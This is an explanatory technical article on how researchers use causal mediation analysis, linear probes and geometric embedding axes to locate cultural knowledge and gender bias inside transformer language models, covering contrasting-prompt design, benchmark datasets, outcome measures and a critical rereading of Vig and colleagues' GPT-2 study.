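# Locating cultural concepts inside transformers with causal mediation and geometric probes

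## What it means to locate a cultural concept in a transformer

Large language models learn a good deal about how people live in different countries, including their festivals, the gods in their myths, and whether a host should open a gift in front of the guest. A growing body of research investigates where this information is inside a model and which internal parts the model relies on when it answers. This matters for correcting errors, because a model that gives a wrong answer about an Indonesian custom may never have learned the custom, or may have learned it but had something else override it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing only a model's answers cannot distinguish these cases.

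Researchers study this question with two kinds of methods. In causal interventions, they change something inside the model while it runs and record the effect on its answer. In geometric methods, they treat the model's internal numbers as points in a space and study the distances, directions and clusters among them.

### From a prompt to the next word

Given a prompt, a language model estimates how likely each possible next word is. Nearly all current models do this with a neural network called a transformer. One prompt is enough to show its parts: "In Indonesia, a guest hands the host a wrapped present. The host opens it". This is a shortened scenario from the test set of Arif and colleagues. According to their source on Indonesian customs, people there do not open gifts immediately. A model that has learned this custom and applies it should give "later" a higher probability than "immediately".

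The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, describe the remaining steps: an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), a series of layers reworks the vectors, and an unembedding matrix turns the result back into tokens. The vectors have 3,072 coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, and 8,192 in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

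Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through every layer of the transformer. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer, the vector that leaves is *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the output of the layer's attention and *m* is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At every token, each head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the tokens before it, then brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The gift prompt ends with the token "it", whose embedding contains nothing about Indonesia. For the country to affect the next word, some head must carry information forward from "Indonesia", either directly or through a token in between, such as "host".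 The MLP, by contrast, transforms each token's vector separately, through a large set of neurons, each of which is a single number that rises or falls with some pattern in the vector.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "it" to score every token in its vocabulary. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. If "later" scores one point higher than "immediately", it is about 2.7 times as likely.

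In research on culture, a location can be a layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream (a particular combination of many coordinates). The researcher also has to choose which tokens to examine. Arif and colleagues took the vector at the point where the answer begins. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026), a study of mythology, averaged over the tokens in a god's name. So two studies can both report a result for the middle layers but describe different stages of the model's processing.

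### What these studies call culture

Some studies use "cultural concepts" to mean facts and entities. Chelombitko and colleagues took 27 roles from a standard index of folk motifs, such as the supreme sky god, and recorded who fills each role in ten traditions, from Greek to Mesopotamian. Such material is attractive because nearly every question has one right answer, although the researchers had to leave out a few roles that a tradition lacks and settle a handful of disputed names.

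Other studies use "cultural concept" to mean values, or what people in a country consider important, usually as measured by a questionnaire such as the World Values Survey. No single answer is correct, because the model has to match a spread of opinion. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, accordingly lists three separate abilities: knowing cultural facts, predicting survey answers, and behaving in line with a culture's values. Etiquette is hard to classify as either knowledge or values. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts a well-known etiquette benchmark under preference, but a model could just as well learn a rule about gifts as a fact.

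Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters for behaviour. Arif and colleagues gave three models either the name of the country or a statement of a relevant value, for example that avoiding offence to others is important, and asked for free-text advice. Two other language models then judged whether the advice matched the documented custom. With only the value, the advice matched in 64.3% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B and 75.1% for Qwen-3.5-27B. With only the country, it matched in 62.9%, 69.4% and 77.4%. Giving the models both raised the country-only scores by 8.4 to 13.0 percentage points, so the two pieces of information are not interchangeable.

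"Culture" can also mean the default culture that a model's answers reflect when the prompt names none. When prompts in the same experiments gave no cultural information, the models' advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States more often than those of other countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Naming the country cut the gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. Arif and colleagues also measured how far the internal vector moved when they added a country's name, and "United States" moved it least in all three models. This measurement doesn't depend on the scoring, which could favour the English-speaking countries if bland advice happens to fit their profiles better. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports a similar lean towards English-speaking cultures when prompts don't specify a culture.

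Cultural defaults differ from cultural knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect both in the same place in a model. For example, a neuron that helps a model recall the Finnish sky god may not affect which country's manners the model assumes.

Almost all of this work studies culture through proxies, which *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) sorts into demographic ones, such as country, religion, age or class, and semantic ones, such as food, kinship terms or etiquette. A study of festivals in one country uses one of each. Country and language are the usual demographic proxies because they are easy to obtain. Every prompt is in some language, but it contains details of belief or local practice only if someone includes them.

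Language is a coarse proxy for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a community health worker in the Oaxacan countryside. Beliefs about illness, clinical norms and resources differ considerably among the three places. A researcher who contrasts Spanish prompts with English ones may find where a model handles Spanish and mistake it for where the model handles a culture. Countries are coarse proxies too, because most of the measured variation in values lies within them, and a national label hides differences of region, class, faith and generation. Arif and colleagues explicitly treat their 75 country profiles as descriptions of preferences, not as rules that hold for everyone.

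AlKhamissi and colleagues go further. Anthropologists see culture as something people enact and dispute in particular situations, but most of the 20 benchmarks the paper examines treat it as a stock of facts or survey attitudes. The sample is small and handpicked, but the criticism also applies to work on model internals, where *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns against reducing varied cultures to simplified vectors. A location for "Indonesian culture" is, strictly, a location for whatever the study's examples of Indonesia have in common, which can still be worth knowing. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reasonably argues that proxies capture part of culture and are useful as long as nobody takes them for the whole.

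### Three claims a location can make

When a paper reports that a cultural concept is located in some part of a model, it may be claiming any of the following:

- The information can be read here. Someone with access to this part of the model could work out, say, which country the prompt concerns. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the country from the internal numbers.
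- The model uses it here. In an ordinary run, the answer depends in part on what this component carries.
- Changing it here changes behaviour. If a researcher alters this component, the answer alters too.

These can differ greatly. Suppose a miniature model completes the gift prompt with "later" when the country is Indonesia and with "immediately" when it is the United States.

Neuron A is 1 for Indonesia and 0 for the United States, so a probe can predict the country from A without error. But nothing later in the model takes input from A, so changing its value does not change the answer.

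Neuron B stays at 0 in both runs, so it carries no information about the country and contributes nothing to either answer. But it is strongly connected to the word "later", so forcing it up to 5 during the American prompt flips the answer.

Neurons C and D have the same sign for Indonesia and opposite signs for the United States, but their individual signs depend on irrelevant details of wording. No weighted sum of C and D separates the countries, so a linear probe on the pair can't reliably recover them. A later layer multiplies C by D, and the product identifies the country exactly. Suppose this product is one of three votes on the country, the other two come from elsewhere in the model, and the answer follows the majority. The model uses the pair every time, yet changing the pair alone never changes the answer, because the other two votes outweigh it. The effect of these routes shows up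 only when two of them are disturbed at once.

Real results are seldom so easy to separate, so it helps to ask which claim each one supports. Chelombitko and colleagues trained probes on 18 open models and could predict a mythological figure's tradition with an average accuracy of 0.79 at the best layer. When asked in English for the figure's name, the same models gave it only 26% of the time. A probe can therefore often recover the tradition when the model answers incorrectly. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because the probe's prompt already contained the name and the model only had to register where it belonged, whereas the question required the model to produce the name. The spelling of the names alone was also enough to predict the tradition with an accuracy of 0.60.

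The claim about use needs different evidence. Yamamoto (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, suppressed fewer than 1% of a model's neurons and saw scores on cultural benchmarks fall by up to 30%, while scores on general language tests barely moved. The stable general scores matter because damage to almost any heavily used part of a network will lower some score. For the claim about change, *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* altered internal features linked to particular cultures and found that the model then mentioned rarer cultural concepts. This kind of intervention may work the way forcing neuron B does. It shows that the features can shift the output, but not whether the model relied on them beforehand.

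### Where the two kinds of method came from

Researchers turned to causal interventions because they were dissatisfied with the two older ways of studying language models, probes and behavioural tests. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which took gender bias as its test case, describes the problems with both. Probes show a correlation between internal vectors and some property, but a vector may hold that information by coincidence without the model ever using it, and it is hard to tell what the model had learned from what the probe learned during its own training. Behavioural tests measure what the model does but don't show which parts are responsible. Intervening on a part and observing the output connects the two. Others had begun to intervene on models too. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used probes to adjust the internal states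 of an older type of language model, and Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic information from transformer states to see how prediction suffered. Neural networks suit this approach unusually well because anyone with a copy of a model can run the same sentence with and without an intervention, whereas a medical researcher can never see the same patient both with and without a drug.

Geometric methods have different origins, partly in sociology. Before transformers, researchers trained word embeddings, which give every word a single vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result is "queen". In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) reasoned that if the difference between "woman" and "man" is a step along a gender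 axis, other pairs of opposites should yield other axes. To get an axis of affluence, they subtracted the vector for "poor" from that for "rich", "worthless" from "priceless", and so on through a list of antonyms, then averaged the differences. Any other word's position on this cultural dimension is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis. Golf and tennis fell on the rich side, boxing and camping fell on the poor side, and baseball was close to neutral.

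"The Geometry of Culture" tested its method against ratings from 398 American respondents, who scored 59 items, such as steak, for class, gender and race on scales from 0 to 100. With vectors trained on Google News, the correlation between the ratings and the items' positions on the matching axes was 0.88 for gender, 0.75 for race and 0.58 for class. With vectors trained on digitised books, it was 0.76, 0.27 and 0.53. A plausible reason for the low race correlation in the books is that an axis from "black" to "white" also picks up what they say about colour. In the paper, a cultural dimension is an axis of meaning within one society's texts, not a measure of how countries differ. The paper does compare periods, using separate vectors for each decade of the twentieth century, and finds that education moved steadily closer to affluence.

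Concepts are harder to locate in a transformer because a token's vector depends on the sentence around it and changes from layer to layer. Transformers also gave researchers a new reason to study directions, since a concept rarely corresponds to one neuron, and a neuron that responds to "car" may also respond to "cat". Many researchers therefore assume that models encode concepts as directions across many neurons, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline applied the antonym method to the embedding matrices of current models and found correlations with American survey ratings of between 0.3 and 0.7. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the middle layers of two Llama models, where the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8. They also intervened on the models by adding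 an axis to the vector of the word being rated. Moving a word towards "beautiful" also changed how the model rated it on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axes. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both these side effects and the intended effect were much weaker.

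## Building contrasting prompts and choosing what to measure

Most studies of where a model represents culture begin by comparing two inputs meant to differ only in culture, such as "What is a popular family game in China?" and the same question about South Korea. The researcher looks at what changes inside the model and in its answer. In practice, the inputs nearly always differ in some other way too. If one prompt is longer, or is in a language the model handles badly, that accidental difference (a confound) can produce an internal change that is mistaken for an effect of culture.

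### Four ways to change the culture

Swapping the country name in a prompt changes the fewest words. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset, *BLEnD*, this way. Native annotators wrote questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and the researchers replaced "your country" with the names of 16 countries and regions. They threw out questions that made sense for only one place, which left 500 templates.

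Country names have associations of their own. In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an embedding model to answer a multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge by picking whichever of the four options was closest to the country's name, without using the question. This got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing. So if a name swap changes a model's answer, the model may only have linked "China" with "chopsticks". Names also differ in how common they are and how many tokens they take up.

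Switching the prompt language changes every token and mixes the cultural cue with the model's skill in that language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by putting BLEnD questions about American life into other languages and asking about other countries in English, with 9,500 questions in all. Across eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on questions about Iran were 0.95 points lower in Persian, which the researchers attribute to models with little or no Persian in their training. The prompt language also doesn't determine which culture a model knows best. In Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on questions about the United States than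 on questions about Spain.

Two countries can also share a language. In Korean, GPT-4 answered 80.95% of BLEnD's short-answer questions correctly for South Korea and 49.32% for North Korea. But the wording of the prompts can still differ. The South Korean version of one question asks which employee benefit people consider most important, while the North Korean version names three (state provisions, commendations and stays at a rest home) and asks which matters most to workers. Pairing these prompts changes the country but also adds a list of likely answers to one of them.

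A third option is to leave the question alone and add a line of context. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, put "I live in [X]" in front of questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The question's words stay the same, but they move to later positions, and the model gains information about the user. That alone seems to matter, since adding "I live in the United States" to an English prompt also changed the scores. GPT-4o refused 64% of the questions about cities when they came without context, so comparing those questions with and without the line would partly measure whether the model answers at all. Comparing "I live in Turkey" with "I live in the United States" is safer. The study's main measure, the gap between stated and unstated context, compares English prompts with the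 line to local-language prompts without it, which changes both the language and the presence of the line. Adding the line to a Turkish prompt and keeping everything else in Turkish is a cleaner test.

The last contrast swaps or adds a culturally marked entity. Veselovsky and colleagues also put a single word before the question, such as a local dish, currency, city or cultural object, and this closed much of the same gap in all the models and languages. A word like "omakase" brings in restaurants along with Japan, so one entity is not enough, and they used four for each culture. A big advantage of entities is that they don't contain the country's name. If the same part of a model responds to both "China" and "renminbi", it is probably doing more than recognising a name.

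### Datasets that supply the questions

Five datasets recur in this research. The sizes of the first two come from the teams that built them. Yamamoto gives the figures for NormAd and WorldValuesBench, and Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe the part of CAMeL-2 they used in *Entangled in Representations*.

| Dataset | Coverage | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 16 countries and regions | 15,000 short-answer and 37,557 multiple-choice questions | Answer questions about everyday life |
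| CulturalBench | 45 countries and regions | 1,696 questions | Answer questions on 17 cultural topics |
| NormAd | 75 countries | About 2,630 stories | Judge whether behaviour fits a country's norms |
| WorldValuesBench | About 64 countries | 260 questions per survey participant | Predict answers to the World Values Survey |
| CAMeL-2 | 14 countries in the part used | 1,862 questions in the part used | Pick out a named food, drink, place or sports entity from a text |

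These counts depend on the release. Yamamoto lists 306,000 multiple-choice questions for BLEnD and about 1,230 questions for CulturalBench.

BLEnD is the natural source of matched pairs because it asks the same questions for every country. Five people from each place answered each question, giving up to three short answers each. The most popular answer got 3.16 votes on average, which is modest agreement. Five people are also a small sample of a country. All five from Ethiopia were men, all five from Assam were women, and three of the five for North Korea had spent less than half their lives there.

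The multiple-choice version exists only in English. Myung and colleagues took the answer with the most votes as correct and drew the wrong options from other countries' answers, using GPT-4 to screen out any that meant the same as an answer from the target country. Most of the wrong options are correct for another country, so a model can't rule them out as implausible and has to connect the answer with the country.

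CulturalBench has firmer answers. People proposed facts about their own culture, an AI assistant helped turn them into difficult questions, and five others from the same place checked each question. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed. But CulturalBench is poor material for pairs, because a question such as what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (packets of tissues) has no obvious counterpart for Peru. It is better for checking whether a location found with BLEnD matters on other questions, which is how Yamamoto used it.

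The benchmark also has a hard version, where the model judges each of the four options true or false and scores only if all four judgements are correct. OpenAI's o1 fell from 89.6% on the easy version to 61.4% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4% on both. Chiu and colleagues read the drop as a sign that multiple choice lets models guess. But some of the drop comes from requiring four correct judgements. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 66% of the time.

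In NormAd, the model reads a short story about an everyday situation and decides whether a character's behaviour fits the norms of a named country. According to Chiu and colleagues, the dataset was built using web sources and a language model, and two people checked 480 of its roughly 2,600 items. Each story is paired with one country, so if a researcher keeps the story and changes the country, the item doesn't provide a correct answer for the new country.

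WorldValuesBench avoids this problem because survey participants everywhere answered the same questions, such as whether they believe in God. People within a country disagree, so Yamamoto asked the model to answer as a person from that country and compared its reply with the most common one there. On a ten-point scale, if the most common answer is 8 and the model says 6, it is two points away out of a possible seven and scores 71. Random answers score about 50, so the scores of 58 to 65 that Yamamoto reports for unaltered models are only about 8 to 15 points better than chance.

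CAMeL-2 uses Arabic posts from X, and the model has to extract an entity from each post, such as the name of a food. Yu and colleagues used it in both Arabic and English. It suits the entity contrast because researchers can compare how a model processes a Moroccan dish and a Mexican one in the same task. But the answer is always in the text, so a model can copy out the name of a dish without knowing who eats it. This makes CAMeL-2 a weak test of whether a model knows about customs.

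### Controls for shortcuts

A control is a task that shares the suspected shortcut with the main one but lacks the cultural content. To control for the country name, Yamamoto used ChatGPT to write CountryRC, a set of 50 short reading problems into which any country can be inserted. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one and works there over the summer. The question asks where he went, and all four options are countries. The model has to identify the right name in the text and carry it forward to the answer, but it needs no knowledge of life in that country. Twenty of the problems mention a second country as a distraction. If part of a model matters as much for these problems as for a cultural question, such as one about family games, it may only be passing along the name. Yamamoto used this comparison to filter out neurons that respond to country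 names.

The filter can remove too much. A model can't answer a question about China without processing the name "China", so the parts that carry the name help produce the cultural answer, even if they hold no cultural knowledge.

Yamamoto's other control keeps the answer options and deletes the question. For a question about preschool snacks in the UK, the prompt contains only "cookie", "egg", "fruit" and "jelly" and an instruction to choose one. This shows which option the model prefers without the question. Because the country is deleted too, the control can't detect word associations of the kind Chiu and colleagues found. To detect those, the researcher needs another version with the country and the options but no question.

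Option order is easy to get wrong. BLEnD lists its options alphabetically, so "yutnori", a Korean board game, will almost always come last, and an internal state that means "choose D" could be mistaken for one that means "Korean". Yu and colleagues shuffled the options. Veselovsky and colleagues, whose questions had two options, ran each question in both orders and averaged the results. When they copied internal states between prompts, they also labelled the options with letters in one prompt and numbers in the other. This let them tell whether the copied state had changed the model's choice or only carried over the label from the first prompt.

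The wrong options in a multiple-choice question determine what we can learn from a model's errors. Yu and colleagues rebuilt BLEnD's multiple-choice questions in two ways. One version takes its wrong options from countries with high, middle and low levels of language resources (roughly, how much digital text and data exists in the main language). The other takes one wrong option from the same part of the world as the country in question and two from elsewhere. If a model picks yutnori as the popular family game in China, it has probably confused China with a neighbouring country, whereas picking Monopoly suggests a bias towards a better-documented culture.

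Three models chose the suspect option only one to four percentage points more often than each of the other wrong ones, so the pull toward it accounts for a small share of the errors. The resource grouping is also a weak test of Western dominance, because it sorts countries by language and puts Algeria, Iran and Mexico in the top group with the United States.

The general language tests that researchers use to rule out overall damage to the model also contain some cultural content. Yamamoto points out that CommonsenseQA, a common choice, includes a question about the island country where ferrets are popular, so some decline in its scores is unsurprising. Yamamoto also wrote four versions of the instructions for most of the tests, because models can be sensitive to phrasing.

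### Choosing the outcome

The researcher then needs to measure how much the answer changed. Accuracy is the simplest measure, and it describes what a user would see. But it changes only when the top answer changes, so it misses drops in the model's confidence that leave that answer in place, and a single pair of prompts gives almost no information.

The alternatives compare the correct answer with a chosen wrong one. The researcher can take the ratio of their probabilities, the difference between their probabilities, or the difference between their logits, which are the scores the model turns into probabilities. The table shows how these measures differ in two invented cases, with values before and after an intervention on the model.

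| Invented case | P(correct) | P(wrong) | Ratio | Probability difference | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0001 → 0.0002 | 6,000 → 3,000 | 0.5999 → 0.5998 | 8.70 → 8.01 |
| Second question | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 2 → 0.5 | 0.30 → −0.30 | 0.69 → −0.69 |

In the first question, the model's output barely changed, yet the ratio fell by 3,000 because its denominator is close to zero. In the second, the model's answer changed and the ratio fell by 1.5. The first question would account for almost all of the average of the two, even though its answer stayed the same.

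The logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio, since both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. Taking the logarithm keeps the measure from growing as sharply as the ratio, but the doubling from 0.0001 to 0.0002 is still half as large on this scale as the complete reversal in the second question.

The probability difference gets this comparison right but understates effects when the model is already confident. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Adding 1 to the logit difference raises the correct answer's probability from 50% to 73%, but if the model starts at 99%, the same increase adds only about 0.6 percentage points. A component could change the logit difference equally in both cases but appear more than thirty times weaker in the second.

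Logit differences handle that case well, but they ignore every other answer. If the probabilities fall from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.0006 and 0.0003, the logit difference stays at 0.69 even though the model now almost always gives some other answer. A sensible approach is to compare components using the logit difference and also report the two raw probabilities or the accuracy. Veselovsky and colleagues define their gap between stated and unstated context as a difference in the probability of the correct answer, which is easy to interpret but understates changes near 0 and 1.

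### A family game in China and South Korea

The family-game question illustrates these choices. Yu and colleagues identify yutnori as the South Korean answer. Suppose the Chinese answer is mahjong and the other two options are Monopoly and dominoes. Each prompt has the question, the four options and then "Answer:". All the results below are invented.

The two prompts are identical up to the country name. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the internal states for "What is a popular family game in" are identical too. If copying them from one run to the other has any effect, there is a mistake in the code.

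The prompts become misaligned at the country name, because "China" is one word and "South Korea" is two. Copying the state at "China" onto "Korea" leaves "South" in place, where later tokens can still attend to it. The text after the name is the same in both prompts, so the researcher can align those tokens by counting back from the end. Veselovsky and colleagues worked at the last token, just before the model answers.

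The outcome is the logit for mahjong's label minus the logit for yutnori's. Say it is +2 for the China prompt and −3 for the South Korea prompt. The researcher copies the last token's state at some middle layer from the China run into the South Korea run, and the outcome rises from −3 to +0.5. The model now answers "mahjong", and the copied state has covered 3.5 of the 5 points between the prompts, or 70%. (This percentage can explode like the ratio if the two prompts start out nearly equal.)

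If mahjong is option A in both prompts, the state may just represent the letter "A". To test this, the researcher reorders the options in one prompt, so that mahjong is A in the China prompt and C in the South Korea prompt. If the model now shifts towards A, the state was carrying a letter, whereas a shift towards C means the state was carrying something about the game or the country.

Suppose the model prefers mahjong to yutnori by 1.5 points when the question is deleted and only the options are left. Then mentioning China has added only 0.5 points to that preference, while mentioning South Korea has taken away 4.5. Most of the contrast comes from the South Korean prompt, so it would be a serious mistake to claim that the contrast shows where the model represents Chinese family life.

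CountryRC provides another check. The researcher copies the same layer's state between two versions of Matthew's internship, one in China and one in South Korea. If this changes the model's answer about where Matthew went, the layer carries the country's name, and that alone can explain the family-game result. In the family-game prompt, if copying the state raises the score for Monopoly more than the score for mahjong, the intervention has mostly removed South Korea, and the model is giving a default answer.

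One question is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the procedure over many templates, usually keeping those where the model answers correctly for both countries, because otherwise there is no correct answer to trace. This filter biases the sample. The models that Myung and colleagues tested gave correct short answers in the local language an average of 79.22% of the time for the United States and 12.18% for Ethiopia. A study that keeps only correct answers will have many American questions and very few Ethiopian ones, and the Ethiopian ones will probably be those with the most widely known answers.

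## Causal mediation analysis, worked through on gender bias

Given a pair of prompts and a way to score the answers, causal mediation analysis measures how much of the difference in score passes through one part of the model. Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of models from OpenAI. Gender bias was a convenient first case because English has two short, common pronouns that can serve as opposite answers. The method's definitions also apply to culture, but some choices that suit "he" and "she" do not.

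### Direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causality, explained the idea in 2001 using the example of a drug that causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headache, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease being treated. So the drug changes a patient's health both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

The total effect is the difference between the patient's health with the drug and without it. For the natural direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. A researcher can create the last two situations inside a model by saving a component's value from one run and writing it into another.

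Vig and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The nurse said that". They measure bias as *y*, the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. Here, *y* is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". If *y* is below 1, the model favours the stereotypical pronoun, and if *y* is 1, it favours neither.

In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio is about 0.14. They then replace "nurse" with "man". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Without rounding the two ratios first, it would be 93.8.)

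To bring in a mediator, write *y*(*a*, *b*) for the ratio when the prompt contains word *a* but the mediator has the value it would take for word *b*. The three effects are then:

- Total effect = *y*(man, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Natural direct effect = *y*(man, nurse) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1
- Natural indirect effect = *y*(nurse, man) / *y*(nurse, nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues average each of these over all their prompts.

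Suppose the mediator is a neuron whose value is 0.2 for "nurse" and 1.5 for "man". These values and the results of the two runs below are invented. When the researcher runs the nurse prompt with the neuron forced to 1.5, the model gives "he" a probability of 5.6% and "she" 20%. When the researcher runs the man prompt with the neuron held at 0.2, the model gives "he" 28% and "she" 2.8%.

| Effect | Word in the prompt | Neuron's value taken from | Ratio *y* | Effect size |
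|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | nurse | nurse | 0.14 | – |
| Total | man | man | 13.1 | 92.6 |
| Natural direct | man | nurse | 10 (invented) | 70.4 |
| Natural indirect | nurse | man | 0.28 (invented) | 1.0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 71.4, well short of the total effect of 92.6, because the neuron contributes differently in each run. Giving it the "man" value raises the ratio by 0.14 in the nurse prompt, but taking that value away lowers the ratio by 3.1 in the man prompt. The two effects add up to the total only if the neuron makes the same difference in both runs, a condition statisticians call "no interaction". A study that copies values in only one direction can therefore miss much of what a component does.

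### What Vig and colleagues tested

To study neurons, they combined 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] cried because", with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts. They then used "man" in place of professions that people associate with women, and "woman" in place of those associated with men. A "neuron" in this study is one coordinate of the vector at the profession word, either in the embedding or after one of the layers.

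They studied attention heads with two sets of sentences about pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, a likely continuation is "was caring", and if "she" is the farmer, "was screaming" fits better. The intervention changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. The outcome is again a ratio, this time of the two continuations' probabilities.

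The researchers ran five sizes of GPT-2, along with a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights as a control. The total effects were:

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
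| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

On the professions, the trained models score so far above the random one that training must have produced the effect. The Winogender results are less convincing, since GPT-2 small scores only twice as high as its random copy. The researchers also filtered the pronoun sentences, dropping those with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this cut Winobias from 160 sentences to 87 and raised the average effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Winogender shrank from 44 sentences to 21. The survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (Nemani, Joel and colleagues, 2023) lists small datasets among the field's common weaknesses.

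GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and on Winobias, changing ten of them was enough to match the effect of changing all 144. The first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. Of the three strongest heads, one attended to the mention of the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that mention, and the third to the mention of the other person.

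The heads' separate effects nearly added up to their joint effect, differing by 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues checked the no-interaction condition for every head and Winobias sentence by comparing the head's contribution in the two runs. Plotted against each other, these contributions lay around a line with a slope of 1.04, with a good deal of scatter (R² = 0.78).

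The neurons with the strongest effects were in the embedding and the first layer, and 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small had as much effect as all of them together. Their separate effects added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3, a difference Vig and colleagues describe as synergy.

### How well the findings hold up

The total effect measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of exactly 1 for "nurse". Any competent model of English should still give a high ratio for "man", and if that ratio were 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1. Much of what the method traces may therefore be ordinary knowledge that men are called "he", and a component with a large indirect effect may carry only that knowledge and no stereotype.

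The synergy among neurons may come largely from measuring their effects with a ratio. Suppose 20 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.27, whatever the others do. Separately, each has an effect of 0.27, and the 20 effects add up to 5.4. Together they multiply the ratio by about 119, for an effect of 118. These invented figures are close to the real ones, yet the neurons in the example don't interact if we measure their effects in logarithms. The heads may seem additive because their effects are small, and compounding small changes gives nearly the same result as adding them.

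Ratios also treat increases and decreases unequally. A component that doubles the ratio scores +1 and one that halves it scores −0.5, even though the two changes would cancel out. Vig and colleagues repeated much of their analysis with other measures and found the same broad patterns, but their conclusion that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias looks weaker. On Winobias, the effect in GPT-2 XL is nearly nine times that in the distilled model when measured as a ratio, between four and five times when measured as a difference between normalised probabilities, and only 1.3 times when measured as total variation distance, which is how far the two answers' probabilities move, regardless of direction. On Winogender, the effect measured as total variation distance does not grow with model size.

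Ten heads match the effect of all 144 because the search picked the heads that raised the effect most. Many of the other 134 lower it, so their contributions partly cancel.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still cites the 4% figure for neurons as evidence that gender bias in GPT-2 is sparse, but the study's design makes a small number almost inevitable. "Nurse" and "man" differ only in their embeddings, so replacing the whole embedding at that position is the same as replacing the word and must produce the total effect. In GPT-2 small, the embedding holds one thirteenth of the neurons in the study, or 7.7%, so needing only 4% is not a dramatic improvement.

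The same design helps explain why early neurons appear so important. The researchers changed neurons only at the profession word. By the later layers, attention has already copied information about the profession to other words, so changing neurons at the original position has less effect. For heads, they measured attention from the pronoun, using different sentences and a different outcome, so the two experiments don't show that gender bias begins in early neurons and then moves to middle heads. Tests on other models gave mixed results. Two models that, like GPT-2, predict text from left to right showed similar sparsity in their heads, but none of the five additional models had quite the same pattern of neurons.

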